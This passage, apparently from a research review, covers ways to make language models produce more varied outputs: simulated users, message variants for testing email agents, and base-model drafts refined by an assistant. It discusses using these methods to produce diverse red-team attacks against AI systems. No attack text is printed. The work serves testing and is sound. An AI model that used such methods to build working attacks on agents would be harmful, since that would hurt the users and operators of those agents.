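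Refinement could raise a base model's low success rate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that BARE, unmodified, could write evaluation sets, but they tested it only on training data. In red teaming, the refiner might refuse to edit the drafts. It might also turn an odd but effective attack into a familiar one, as seems to have happened to some extent with the emails.

### Simulated users and test messages

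Many tests of chatbots and agents need a model to play the user. If the simulated user always reacts in the same way, the test will miss failures that other reactions would trigger. Zhang and colleagues had models play people whom a persuader asked to donate up to $2 to charity, then compared the spread of donations with that of real participants, using a distance that is 0 when the two spreads match. The distance was 0.390 with ordinary prompting, 0.287 when the model listed possible replies at each turn, and 0.198 with Verbalized Sampling. A small model fine-tuned on real conversations came closer still, at 0.119.

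The average error for each individual conversation fell only slightly, from 0.649 to 0.625. The method made the simulated group more realistic but did little to improve the model's predictions of what a particular person would do. This limitation is acceptable for a tester who needs a wide range of users.

*CogGym* (2026) reports a similar benefit for predicting how people's answers vary. On text tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's explicit predictions had a median divergence of 0.11 from the human answers, compared with 0.29 for ten repeated samples of its own answers. Some of that gap is unavoidable because ten samples can only roughly estimate a distribution.

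*Lost in the Request* (2026) adapts this idea to study how the phrasing of a message affects email agents. A model rewriting one message at a time kept reusing the same opening, so the tests would have measured the effect of a single phrase. The researchers instead asked for six versions in one response and assigned each a different framing from a prepared menu. After discarding faulty versions, a program chose the one whose opening words were least common among the versions it had already kept. Because people supplied the framings, this variety does not depend on what the model would produce by default.

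The evidence on generating research hypotheses is indirect. Zhang and colleagues mention hypothesis generation as a possible use but did not test it. The planning prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues, which made sets of stories and slogans more varied, also relies on a list.

### Costs and access

Drafts from a base model need more checking than drafts from an assistant. Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-4o one generated mathematics problem among three real ones and asked it to find the poor one. Random guessing would fail 75% of the time. GPT-4o failed 44% of the time with the base model's problems and 54% after refinement, so even the refined problems were often recognisable. For research ideas, where an expert may have to read every draft, the extra checking could cancel much of the benefit.

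Prompting a base model also relies mainly on examples. With the coding questions, the base model reused phrases from the examples, and its output was less varied than the assistant's. A red team that supplies three example attacks could therefore get many variations on those three. Changing the examples between requests might help, though it did not help GPT-4o with mathematics problems.

Base models can also refuse requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* found that one Qwen base model refused nearly all direct harmful requests.

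For users of closed models, the largest practical obstacle is access. Switching between models during generation requires both versions, and restoring layers requires their weights. BARE is more flexible because its two models can come from different developers. When GPT-4o refined drafts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, the fine-tuned model solved 32.8% of the mathematics problems, compared with 30.8% when the drafts came from the much larger Llama assistant. A red team could pair a small open base model with a strong closed assistant. The drafts would be limited to ideas the small model can produce, so they might still miss attacks that require a detailed understanding of a new system.
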